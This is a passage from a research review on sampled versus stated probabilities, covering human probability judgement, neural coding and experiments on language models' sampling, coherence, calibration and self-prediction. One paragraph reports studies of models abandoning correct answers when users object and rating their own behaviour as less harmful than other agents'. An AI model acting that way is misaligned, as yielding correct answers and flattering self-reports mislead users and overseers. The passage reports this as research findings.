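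Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, drew a different conclusion from the data of Zhu and colleagues. The Bayesian sampler limits how extreme an answer can be, as with the ceiling of 0.86 above, but Powell found that 41% of answers in the first experiment and 60% in the second fell outside the limits that the best estimates implied. To fit the model to individual answers, he had to treat at least a quarter of them as random responses, compared with 11% and 4% for a noise model. He still agreed with Zhu and colleagues that people imagine frosty days directly when they judge the chance of ice given frost.

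The results on conditional probabilities and the mean-variance line support the Bayesian sampler, while the most extreme answers support the noise account. People may well both misread samples and correct their estimates, since Sundh and colleagues' test cannot rule out that combination. Powell's result also depends on assumptions about how people round their answers.

Neither model's success would show that people could not have held these beliefs explicitly. "Icy" and "frosty" can combine in only four ways, so three stored numbers would be enough to answer all 20 questions about them. Sundh and colleagues also acknowledge that adding enough noise to the log odds can produce a similar mean-variance line. A brain that evaluates probabilities exactly but reports them noisily could therefore pass the same test.

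### Asking people for random items

Experimenters can also ask people to produce samples aloud. In a study described on the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, people learned syllables arranged in one or two dimensions and then tried to say them in random order. They favoured neighbouring syllables and avoided repeats, and the patterns depended on the arrangement. A model that moves to a nearby item and tends to continue in the same direction fitted the sequences better than one based on learned habits.

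This resembles the small steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo more than a series of independent draws. Successive samples in such a chain repeat much of the same information, so people could be drawing a longer chain of related samples than the three to seven that Sundh and colleagues estimated. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a model that also covers choices, confidence and response times.

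Spicer and colleagues, from the University of Warwick project, reported in 2026 that the outcomes people generate for risky choices reveal biased sampling, and that each outcome depends on earlier ones. An experimenter who only counts the outcomes may therefore get the person's credences wrong. Studying rankings avoids the question of how people turn samples into numbers. In *Evaluating the role of mental sampling in probability judgments*, Liu, Bröder and Singmann (2025) found that people's illogical rankings follow a predictable pattern.

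Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths introduced another way to draw samples from a person in 2008. The person sees two pictures and chooses the better example of, say, a giraffe. A computer then changes the winner slightly and offers the new version as a rival. If the person chooses x′ over x with probability

P(x′) ÷ [P(x′) + P(x)]

the winners form a Markov chain, and their long-run frequencies match the person's distribution for giraffes. With Richard Shiffrin, they used this method in 2010 to recover people's ideas of giraffes, horses, cats and dogs from stick figures with nine adjustable parameters. Few people could describe such a distribution in words. But the computer proposes the pictures, and the person only has to compare their probabilities, which is closer to what an evaluator does than to sampling.

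### Neural samples and neural parameters

József Fiser, Pietro Berkes, Gergő Orbán and Máté Lengyel set out the neural sampling hypothesis in 2010. In its simplest form, each neuron represents a feature that a scene may contain, such as an edge in a particular place, and its activity at any moment is one guess about that feature. Together, the activity of all the neurons is a sample of the whole scene. If an image is ambiguous, the activity keeps changing, and each interpretation appears in proportion to its probability.

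Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget had proposed a rival in 2006, the probabilistic population code, in which the spike counts of many neurons encode the parameters of a distribution. Suppose neuron i responds most strongly to an object at position sᵢ, and its average response falls off along a bell curve of width σ. If the preferred positions are evenly spaced, the spike counts rᵢ have Poisson variability and no position is more likely beforehand, the counts encode a normal distribution with

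mean = Σ rᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ rᵢ

variance = σ² ÷ Σ rᵢ

If σ is 20 degrees, 16 spikes give a standard deviation of 5 degrees and 64 spikes give 2.5 degrees. The brain can combine two senses by adding their spike counts. If vision provides 16 spikes centred on 40 degrees and hearing provides 48 centred on 44 degrees, the total is 64 spikes centred on 43 degrees, which is the correct Bayesian average.

Such a code is explicit, because the counts determine the probability of every position. It is also available at once, while sampling takes time. Fiser and colleagues argued that sampling is better when there are many related features, because a sampler needs only about one neuron per feature, while the number of parameters in an explicit code can grow exponentially. But as with Icard's furnished rooms, a distribution with enough structure may need few parameters.

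Berkes, Orbán, Lengyel and Fiser tested the sampling hypothesis in 2011. If an animal's internal model fits its environment, then

average over scenes of P(features | scene) = P(features)

On the sampling hypothesis, activity in the dark consists of samples from the animal's prior. Activity during natural films, taken over many scenes, should contain each pattern as often as activity in the dark does. The researchers recorded from 16 electrodes in the visual cortex of awake ferrets at four ages and noted which electrodes picked up spikes in each two-millisecond interval, which gives 65,536 possible patterns. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between activity in the dark and activity during natural films fell with age. Activity in the dark matched activity during natural films better than it matched activity during artificial images.

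Michael Okun and colleagues replied in 2012 that the match might have little to do with learned features. They found in anaesthetized rats and cats that fluctuations in the overall firing rate largely determine how often each pattern occurs, so two conditions can have similar patterns just because their overall activity rises and falls in similar ways. Fiser and colleagues responded in 2013 that this was a poor test of the role of correlations between neurons. Recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, published by Carsen Stringer and colleagues in 2019, pose another difficulty. Much of the activity in the dark followed the animals' facial movements and overlapped very little with the activity that images produced, so at least in mice, much of it does not look like imagined scenes.

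Other recordings support each side. Orbán and colleagues showed in 2016 that a sampling model reproduces several ways in which the variability of visual neurons depends on the stimulus, including the drop in variability when an image appears. In 2020 Edgar Walker and colleagues decoded a whole likelihood function over orientation from activity in monkeys' visual cortex on each trial. The function's width helped predict the animals' choices, as expected if the activity encodes uncertainty that the brain uses.

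These findings are compatible, because the same activity can fit both descriptions. Sabyasachi Shivkumar and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a model in which neurons sample the strengths of small features in an image. The firing rates of those neurons also form a probabilistic population code for a different variable that an experimenter chooses, such as the orientation of a pattern. A brain could therefore use the same spikes to sample the details of a scene and to explicitly represent a distribution over one simple property of it. The Bayesian sampler can also be described both ways. If four of five simulated tomorrows are rainy, the five outcomes are samples of the weather, and the counts 4 and 1 are parameters of a distribution over the chance of rain.

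## Experiments comparing the distributions language models state with those they sample

Neuroscientists can only infer whether a brain uses samples or parameters, but a researcher can ask a language model for both a distribution and a series of draws. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three ways to measure a model's credence: asking it for a number, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the probability it gives to an answer such as "True". The first method gives a stated distribution and the second a sampled one.

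In most direct comparisons so far, language models' stated answers are closer to the truth than their sampled ones. If sampling let a model represent beliefs it cannot write out, the sampled answers should be closer.

### Coins, dice and random numbers

In the simplest experiments, researchers give a model a distribution and ask it for a sample. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023), Renda, Hopkins and Carbin asked the LLaMA models for random numbers between 0 and 1, and for sentences from a small grammar. The grammar gives each of its 468 sentences a known probability, such as 1% for "cat liked cat". With enough examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to a uniform distribution of numbers. All the models struggled to match the grammar's probabilities better than a distribution picked at random. According to *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024), GPT-4 and other chatbots could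 sometimes name the right distribution, but their samples from it often failed statistical tests.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models for 100 separate flips of each of 101 imaginary coins, whose probability of landing on 1 ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In all four models, the frequency of 1s differed from the correct probability by about 0.2 on average, while a perfect sampler would be off by about 0.03 through chance alone. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the error. But Llama was good at judging whether 100 flips made by a computer program came from a given coin, and it often judged that its own flips did not come from the coin it was supposed to imitate.

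Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When each draw was a separate request, ten models passed none of the tests. The models did modestly better when they wrote 1,000 draws in a single response, where later numbers can make up for earlier ones.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A every time. Over five such tasks, the total variation distance between the draws and the target distribution averaged 0.52. The average fell to 0.03 when they asked for the probabilities, or for a list of 20 draws in one response.

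However, when Jang and colleagues compared ten lists for each task, the items were in almost the same order every time. For a fair coin, the lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. GPT-4o was evidently constructing a sequence with the right proportions, which is closer to describing the distribution than to sampling from it 20 times.

They repeated the test on five other models. The table shows each model's favourite when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and its average distance from the target when it made separate draws in the five tasks:

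| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |

When the five newer models wrote lists instead, the distance was never more than 0.05 on any task.

These results are weak evidence about belief, because the prompt already gives the model the distribution. The model can state the distribution by copying it, but to sample from it, the model has to follow an instruction to behave randomly. A person who fails to say "heads" exactly 70% of the time on request may still have good credences about coins.

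### Post-training, prompts and decoding

The software that runs a model uses real random bits to draw each token. These bits have almost no effect if the model gives one token nearly all the probability. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o made its preferred answer more than a million times as likely as the next one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

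Much of this concentration comes from post-training, in which developers train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. Jang and colleagues compared three models of seven or eight billion parameters before and after post-training. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage, it rose at each of three stages, from 0.24 to 0.32, then 0.41, then 0.44. Further training on ordinary text and code did not increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens of such data scored 0.17. Renda and colleagues had also found in 2023 that instruction tuning increased the error.

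A plausible reason is that post-training usually rewards each answer separately. If answer A gets a slightly higher reward than answer B, a model maximizes its reward by always giving A. But the models did not sample well before post-training either, and all three failed both tasks with five unequal options.

Asking a model to reason through a sampling procedure doesn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to write a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer, for example by choosing A if the number was below 0.7. The average distance was still 0.48. GPT-4o's "random" numbers cluster around 0.55, so this rule would usually give A even if the model followed it perfectly. In some tasks, the model also ignored the number it had written.

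*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same gap between understanding a distribution and sampling from it in Gemini and Qwen3 models. The models mainly lack a usable source of random numbers. They can convert given samples from one standard distribution into samples from another, which takes no randomness. They can work through a pseudorandom generator in writing if the prompt supplies the code and a seed, but this takes too much computation to be practical for repeated draws.

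An outside program can supply some of the randomness. Xiao and colleagues had a program flip a fair coin and show the result to the model, which then decided whether to keep it, as in rejection sampling. To imitate a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.3, the model should keep every 0 and about 43% of the 1s. The model still has to make some random choices, but the method reduced Llama's average error from 0.20 to 0.06.

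Training can also repair part of the damage. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, studied a small Qwen2.5 model that gave heads a probability of 0.678 when told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005. The best change to the prompt or decoding that they tried removed only 19% of the sampling error. They then trained the model by running it many times on each prompt and rewarding each run according to its outcome x:

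reward = 2 × (target probability of x − share of the other runs with outcome x)

Suppose the target for heads is 30%, and 9 of 11 runs give heads. For each run with heads, 8 of the other 10 also gave heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1. For each run with tails, 1 of the other 10 also gave tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2. Training therefore makes tails more common until about 30% of runs give heads.

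After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the model gave heads a probability of 0.041 for a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005. This was down from 0.678 but still eight times too high. The model also improved on kinds of distribution outside the training set, though its typical error there was still large, 0.38 more than a perfect sampler's. So a model's failure to sample on request is at least partly a result of its training rather than a fixed limit on what such a network can do.

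### Opinion polls

Polls are a better test of belief, because the model has to rely on what it learned about the distribution during training. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to predict the spread of opinion in different demographic groups. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the real distributions was 0.204 when it stated a distribution and 0.237 when it wrote out a sequence of simulated answers. Human guessers, who stated their distributions, scored 0.250. The difference between GPT-4's two methods is small, perhaps because a sequence written in one response is partly a description of the distribution.

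Jang and colleagues found a much larger difference with separate requests. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five options on an ordered scale. For each question, they asked GPT-4o to answer as 100 different people, describing each person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The resulting distributions differed from the real ones by 0.46 on average. When they instead asked for the overall distribution in a single request, the average difference was 0.22.

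The simulated people varied too little. When Jang and colleagues asked a simulated person the same question 50 times, the answer was the same every time in 57% of the combinations they tested. Choosing simulated people who matched the actual respondents did not help. Sampling also did no better than stating the distribution where the model's knowledge was poor. On the 25 questions with the worst stated distributions, those distributions were off by 0.34 and the sampled ones by 0.49.

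Varying the prompt recovered some of the missing information. Shuffling the options and rephrasing the question for each simulated person reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36, at no extra cost. The variation did more than add noise, since it brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones. In two smaller models, it also moved the combined answers towards the distribution the same model stated when asked. Changing the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

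This is good evidence that a chatbot's repeated answers can leave out knowledge it can state. It is weaker evidence against sampling in general, because post-training had already concentrated these models' answers and each distribution covers only five options. Sampling has a clearer potential advantage with complete questionnaires, since there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ ways to answer all 100 questions. A better test would be whether the answers within simulated questionnaires have the right correlations.

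### Whether stated probabilities agree with one another

A stated distribution is less useful if its numbers contradict one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about events in 2025, such as rainy or cold weather in England. They asked about each event and combination of events separately, then checked several laws of probability, including

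P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When the models' probability judgements were combined in formulas that should equal zero, the results deviated from zero in much the same way as people's. The deviation was larger when a formula added more judgements than it subtracted, as it would be if every judgement had the same upward bias. Larger models made smaller errors. When Zhu and Griffiths asked the same question five times, the answers varied most if their average was near 0.5.

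Both patterns fit the Bayesian sampler, the theory that people correct a few imagined samples with a prior. If a model drew five samples per judgement and used a uniform prior, the sum above would average 1/7. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation but acknowledge that errors in reading the samples would produce the same overall patterns.

Neither pattern shows that a language model draws hidden samples before it states a number. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would also produce a result 0.5 away from zero in the formula above. Numbers between 0 and 1 must have a small variance if their average is close to 0 or 1, whatever process produces them.

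The best current models are much more consistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability, which also gives the overall probability of an answer when a model can reason in several ways. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful. If it gives a claim a probability of 0.9 when the source is careful and 0.4 when it is careless, its overall probability for the claim should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one to fit another.

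GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the sums by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which remained when Potash reworded the questions. More reasoning did not make a model more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900.

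When Gemini's two answers clearly disagreed, the sum of the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Breaking a belief into parts therefore doesn't always make it more accurate. In every model, larger disagreements went with larger errors, so someone who doesn't know the right answer can treat a large disagreement as a warning.

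These are sums over a few possibilities, such as three causes of a fault. The results show that good current models can state consistent credences about problems of this size, but not what happens when there are too many possibilities to add up. Potash also compares stated numbers only with each other, not with samples, so GPT-5.4 and others of its generation remain the newest models in the sampling experiments above.

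### Recovering priors from chains of answers

Some experiments use sampling to extract beliefs that a model does not readily state. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they proceeded as follows:

1. Tell GPT-4 a man's current age, such as 40, and ask how old he will be when he dies.
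2. If the answer is 78, draw a new age at random between 1 and 78.
3. Ask the question again with the new age, and continue for 12 rounds.

If each answer is a random draw from the probabilities a Bayesian would hold after learning the man's age, the procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The frequencies of the answers then eventually match the prior, whatever the first age was. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains for each quantity and found priors broadly like people's for lifespans, film lengths and cake baking times. For the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate, GPT-4's answers were more realistic than people's.

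They also asked about events on which GPT-4 tended to avoid direct predictions. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These draws seem to reveal beliefs that the model will not state. Its reluctance does not show that it cannot compute the probabilities, because its developers may have trained it to be cautious about making predictions.

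The method also depends on the answers being random draws, as Cui and Yu (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* They examined a version where the model is given ten coin flips and predicts the number of heads in the next 100. A program then uses that prediction as the coin's bias for ten new flips. GPT-4's chains had ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, which Zhu and Griffiths interpreted as a prior that coins are heavily biased.

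Cui and Yu showed that a model with no such prior could produce the same result. If the model always copies the observed frequency, 7 heads in 10 flips lead it to predict 70 in 100. The next ten flips might give 8 heads, and the ten after that 6. The number of heads drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10 and stays there. Chains that start with 7 heads end at 10 in 70% of cases, and chains that start with 3 do so in 30%.

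A true prior should not depend on the starting point, so Cui and Yu varied it. GPT-4o mini's results changed as the copying rule predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended with similar distributions centred on 50% heads from every starting point. For lifespans, all the models they tested passed this check.

But passing this test doesn't prove that the answers are draws from the model's beliefs. A model that always predicted 78 for men under 70, and current age plus ten for men 70 and over, would also give results that soon stopped depending on the starting age. The program would supply all the randomness by choosing the ages. The recovered distribution would be a distribution of best guesses, and would be much too narrow if the model was uncertain.

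In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tried to recover the colours that GPT-4 associates with six objects, such as a lemon. In one method, they repeatedly asked GPT-4 for a colour code. In another, GPT-4 repeatedly chose between two similar colours, as a person would in Sanborn and Griffiths's method. The second method gave a distribution closer to people's for every object except strawberries.

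The chains' colours still matched people's poorly, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. This was partly because each chain had only 500 samples to spread over 1,800 possible colour ranges. The experiment also doesn't compare sampling with stating a distribution, since both methods collect samples.

### Thinking of a number

Sampled answers can also contradict one another. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked whether it was 1 in some conversations, 2 in others, and so on, with 200 conversations for each number. If a model chooses a number x and answers truthfully, then

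P(yes to "is it 1?") + … + P(yes to "is it 10?") = 1

This is true even if the model chooses a different number in each conversation, because every choice produces a yes to exactly one of the ten questions.

The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, which almost always answered no, whichever number the question mentioned. For the other six, it ranged from 0.2 for o3-mini to 1.2 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and 7 got the most yes answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to how plausible each guess is. Any one guess out of ten is probably wrong, so "no" is the more likely text.

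The total for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o varied with the range. It was 1.09 for ten numbers, which looks like success, but 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. Changing the temperature or truncating the distribution made little difference to the result for ten numbers.

A total of 1 would not prove that the model had chosen a number, because a model that had chosen nothing would also have a total of 1 if it answered yes to each number exactly as often as it would have picked it. Totals near 0 are more informative because no distribution over the ten numbers could produce them. The yes-or-no frequencies therefore cannot all be credences about a single hidden choice. Anyone who treats a model's sampling frequencies as its beliefs has to explain why those frequencies depend so much on the form of the question.

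Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot playing twenty questions never commits to an object, even when it claims to have thought of one. Many objects are consistent with its answers so far, and each new answer rules some of them out. The paper compares this to a superposition, but does not suggest that the model contains an explicit list of the remaining objects. On this account, the model represents its options through what it might go on to write, much as a sampler represents a distribution it cannot list.

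A model that plays this way has to keep each new answer consistent with its earlier ones. Huang and colleagues tested this by asking up to 250 questions per game, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

The lack of a fixed choice explains only part of this. When Huang and colleagues named the object in the prompt and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of its failures could therefore have come from mistakes in comparing objects.

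In an exchange in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), a chatbot said that it had not stored a secret word and had been checking letters against any word that fitted the board. A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but no secret word appeared in the conversation. A model can commit to one word if the software lets it write the word in private notes and reread them on each turn. The notes then explicitly record its choice, even though it may have made that choice by sampling.

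## Repeated sampling as a measure of a language model's confidence

A language model's sampled answers are often a better guide than its stated confidence to whether it has a fact right, though they are a poor guide to the spread of public opinion. An experimenter measures confidence by asking the same question many times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and treating each group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. In an example from Keeling and Street, a model is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. If it names David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

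Suppose ten answers to a question fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their entropy measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings 2.30.

Ten draws give only a rough estimate. The standard error of the 0.6 is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10), or about 0.15, so the model might really give that answer half or three-quarters of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 96 draws.

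### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced this entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, in 2023. Its best-known test, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), used it to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model that cannot reliably identify the target of the drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one run and a similar wrong one on the next.

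Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic word problems. They drew ten answers to each question, used GPT-3.5 to compare the answers in pairs, and grouped two answers together if each implied the other in the context of the question. They then added up the probabilities that the tested model gave to the answers in each group, although counting the answers worked about as well.

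Farquhar and colleagues mainly scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and the entropy of the exact wordings averaged 0.69. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.69. They conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

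The method can group answers incorrectly. One model was asked several times when a television service launched, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate it from fewer samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that entropy is the wrong measure in some cases and proposes a replacement.

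### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

A high AUROC shows only that confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Calibration is more demanding, because answers that make up 70% of the samples should be right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, drawing 50 answers to each question.

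Nearly all base models, which have only been trained to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, whether they had under a billion parameters or many more. Models that had also been through post-training were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed good after training on example answers but became much worse after further training on which of two answers is preferable.

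Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would help the model predict its training text, reducing its average loss by about 0.023 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

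But a language model can only make the adjustment one token at a time. To lower the 70% to 60%, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 − 0.36g

and rescale the results. Here g is the probability that the finished answer will be the most common one if the model writes that token next. If the model starts with "Paris", g may be 1 and the multiplier 0.64. If it starts with "It's", the answer is still open, so g may be 0.7 and the multiplier 0.75.

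The model therefore needs g, which is a sum over everything it might go on to write. In effect, it needs an evaluator for the meaning of its answer before it has written that answer. The evaluator doesn't have to assess whether the answer is true, because g describes only what the model is likely to answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and training them to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's own answers. This worked best when the model was well calibrated.

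Written reasoning makes the prediction much harder, because the added weights have to predict where the reasoning will lead. When base models reasoned in writing, they were poorly calibrated on mathematics and underconfident on school word problems. If a model reaches the right answer on 60% of runs and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, the most common answer in 50 samples is almost always right, even though only about 60% of the samples give it.

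This is evidence against using calibrated language models as examples of samplers without evaluators, because their shares are most reliable where the network can easily learn to compute them directly. The evidence is not conclusive. The test of the added weights covered one model family and one set of mathematics questions, and parts of the theory rest on plausible assumptions. The evidence also shows only a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the models compute g when they answer.

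### Whether models can predict their own answers

A model's activations may contain an estimate that does not appear in its output. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a simple weighted sum of a model's activations, taken before it writes anything, can predict how often it will solve a mathematics or coding problem. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that Llama, GPT and Claude models all overestimated their chance of success when asked to state it for 1,140 coding tasks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers a possible reason. In three open models, the activations that track accuracy and those that determine the stated number lie in unrelated directions, so one can change without the other.

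*SelfReflect* (2025) is the most direct test of whether models can write out their own distributions over answers. It asked 20 models to summarize all the answers they might give to a question and say which were most likely. The models generally could not do this on their own, but they could summarize the distribution faithfully when shown repeated samples of their own answers.

Models sometimes do better at predicting a single choice. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and proceeded as follows:

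1. Let the model reason in writing ten times, and average the probabilities it gives the two options.
2. Ask it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning.
3. Ask it to choose immediately, as a baseline.

GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate choices to the choices it made after reasoning. It could therefore estimate something about the sum over its reasoning texts without writing any of them. Across the study's four tasks, models also predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models did.

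However, asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that the request made Qwen3 32B spread its attention over more of the text. Copying this attention pattern into the run where the model chose immediately produced about 24% of the difference between the two answers.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a stricter test of self-knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school subject when the user objects. They tested three of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both with and without reasoning. When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what it actually did. Seeing the exact test questions raised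 the correlation to 0.24.

But the models did just as well (0.28) when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better (0.35). Frontier models did not predict themselves significantly better than smaller ones. This suggests that the models were mostly using general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. They also rated their own behaviour as less harmful than that of a generic AI agent.

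Training can bring out more of what a model knows about its own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. But Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changes the behaviour, so the model partly learns to describe how it behaved before the training.

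*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. It cites Song and colleagues, who found that models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Some networks thus seem to contain the information needed for an evaluator, but asking for it in words is an unreliable way to get it.

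### Sampled shares, token probabilities and stated confidence

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, compared stated confidence with sampled shares for five commercial models, with 50 answers per question. They measured the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Zero is perfect. The results for SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level ones, were:

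| Model | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, sampled | Last Exam, stated | Last Exam, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Across all three sets of questions, sampled shares had the smaller error in 12 of 15 cases, but they were still far from calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer to a SimpleQA question about 84% of the time, but was right on only 48% of the questions. The comparison is slightly biased against stated confidence, because an answer without a readable confidence counted as 100% confident.

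Token probabilities can be a better or worse measure of confidence than the confidence a model states, depending on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models and measured the probability of each answer's tokens in several contexts. After the prompt that had produced the answer, these probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. After the question alone, their AUROC for the same answers was 0.57.

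The few comparisons of all three kinds of measure do not clearly rank them either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found that agreement among its sampled answers correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "True" when judging its own answer. The uncertainty in these figures is larger than the differences between them.

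Smaller models' stated confidence may contain almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with three to nine billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A preregistered attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state the level of agreement among its sampled answers failed, and only a version devised afterwards had some success.

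### Confidence before and after reasoning

Reasoning models complicate these comparisons, because confidence before reasoning and confidence after it are different quantities. *CALIBER* (2026) defines them as

before = P(correct | question)

after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

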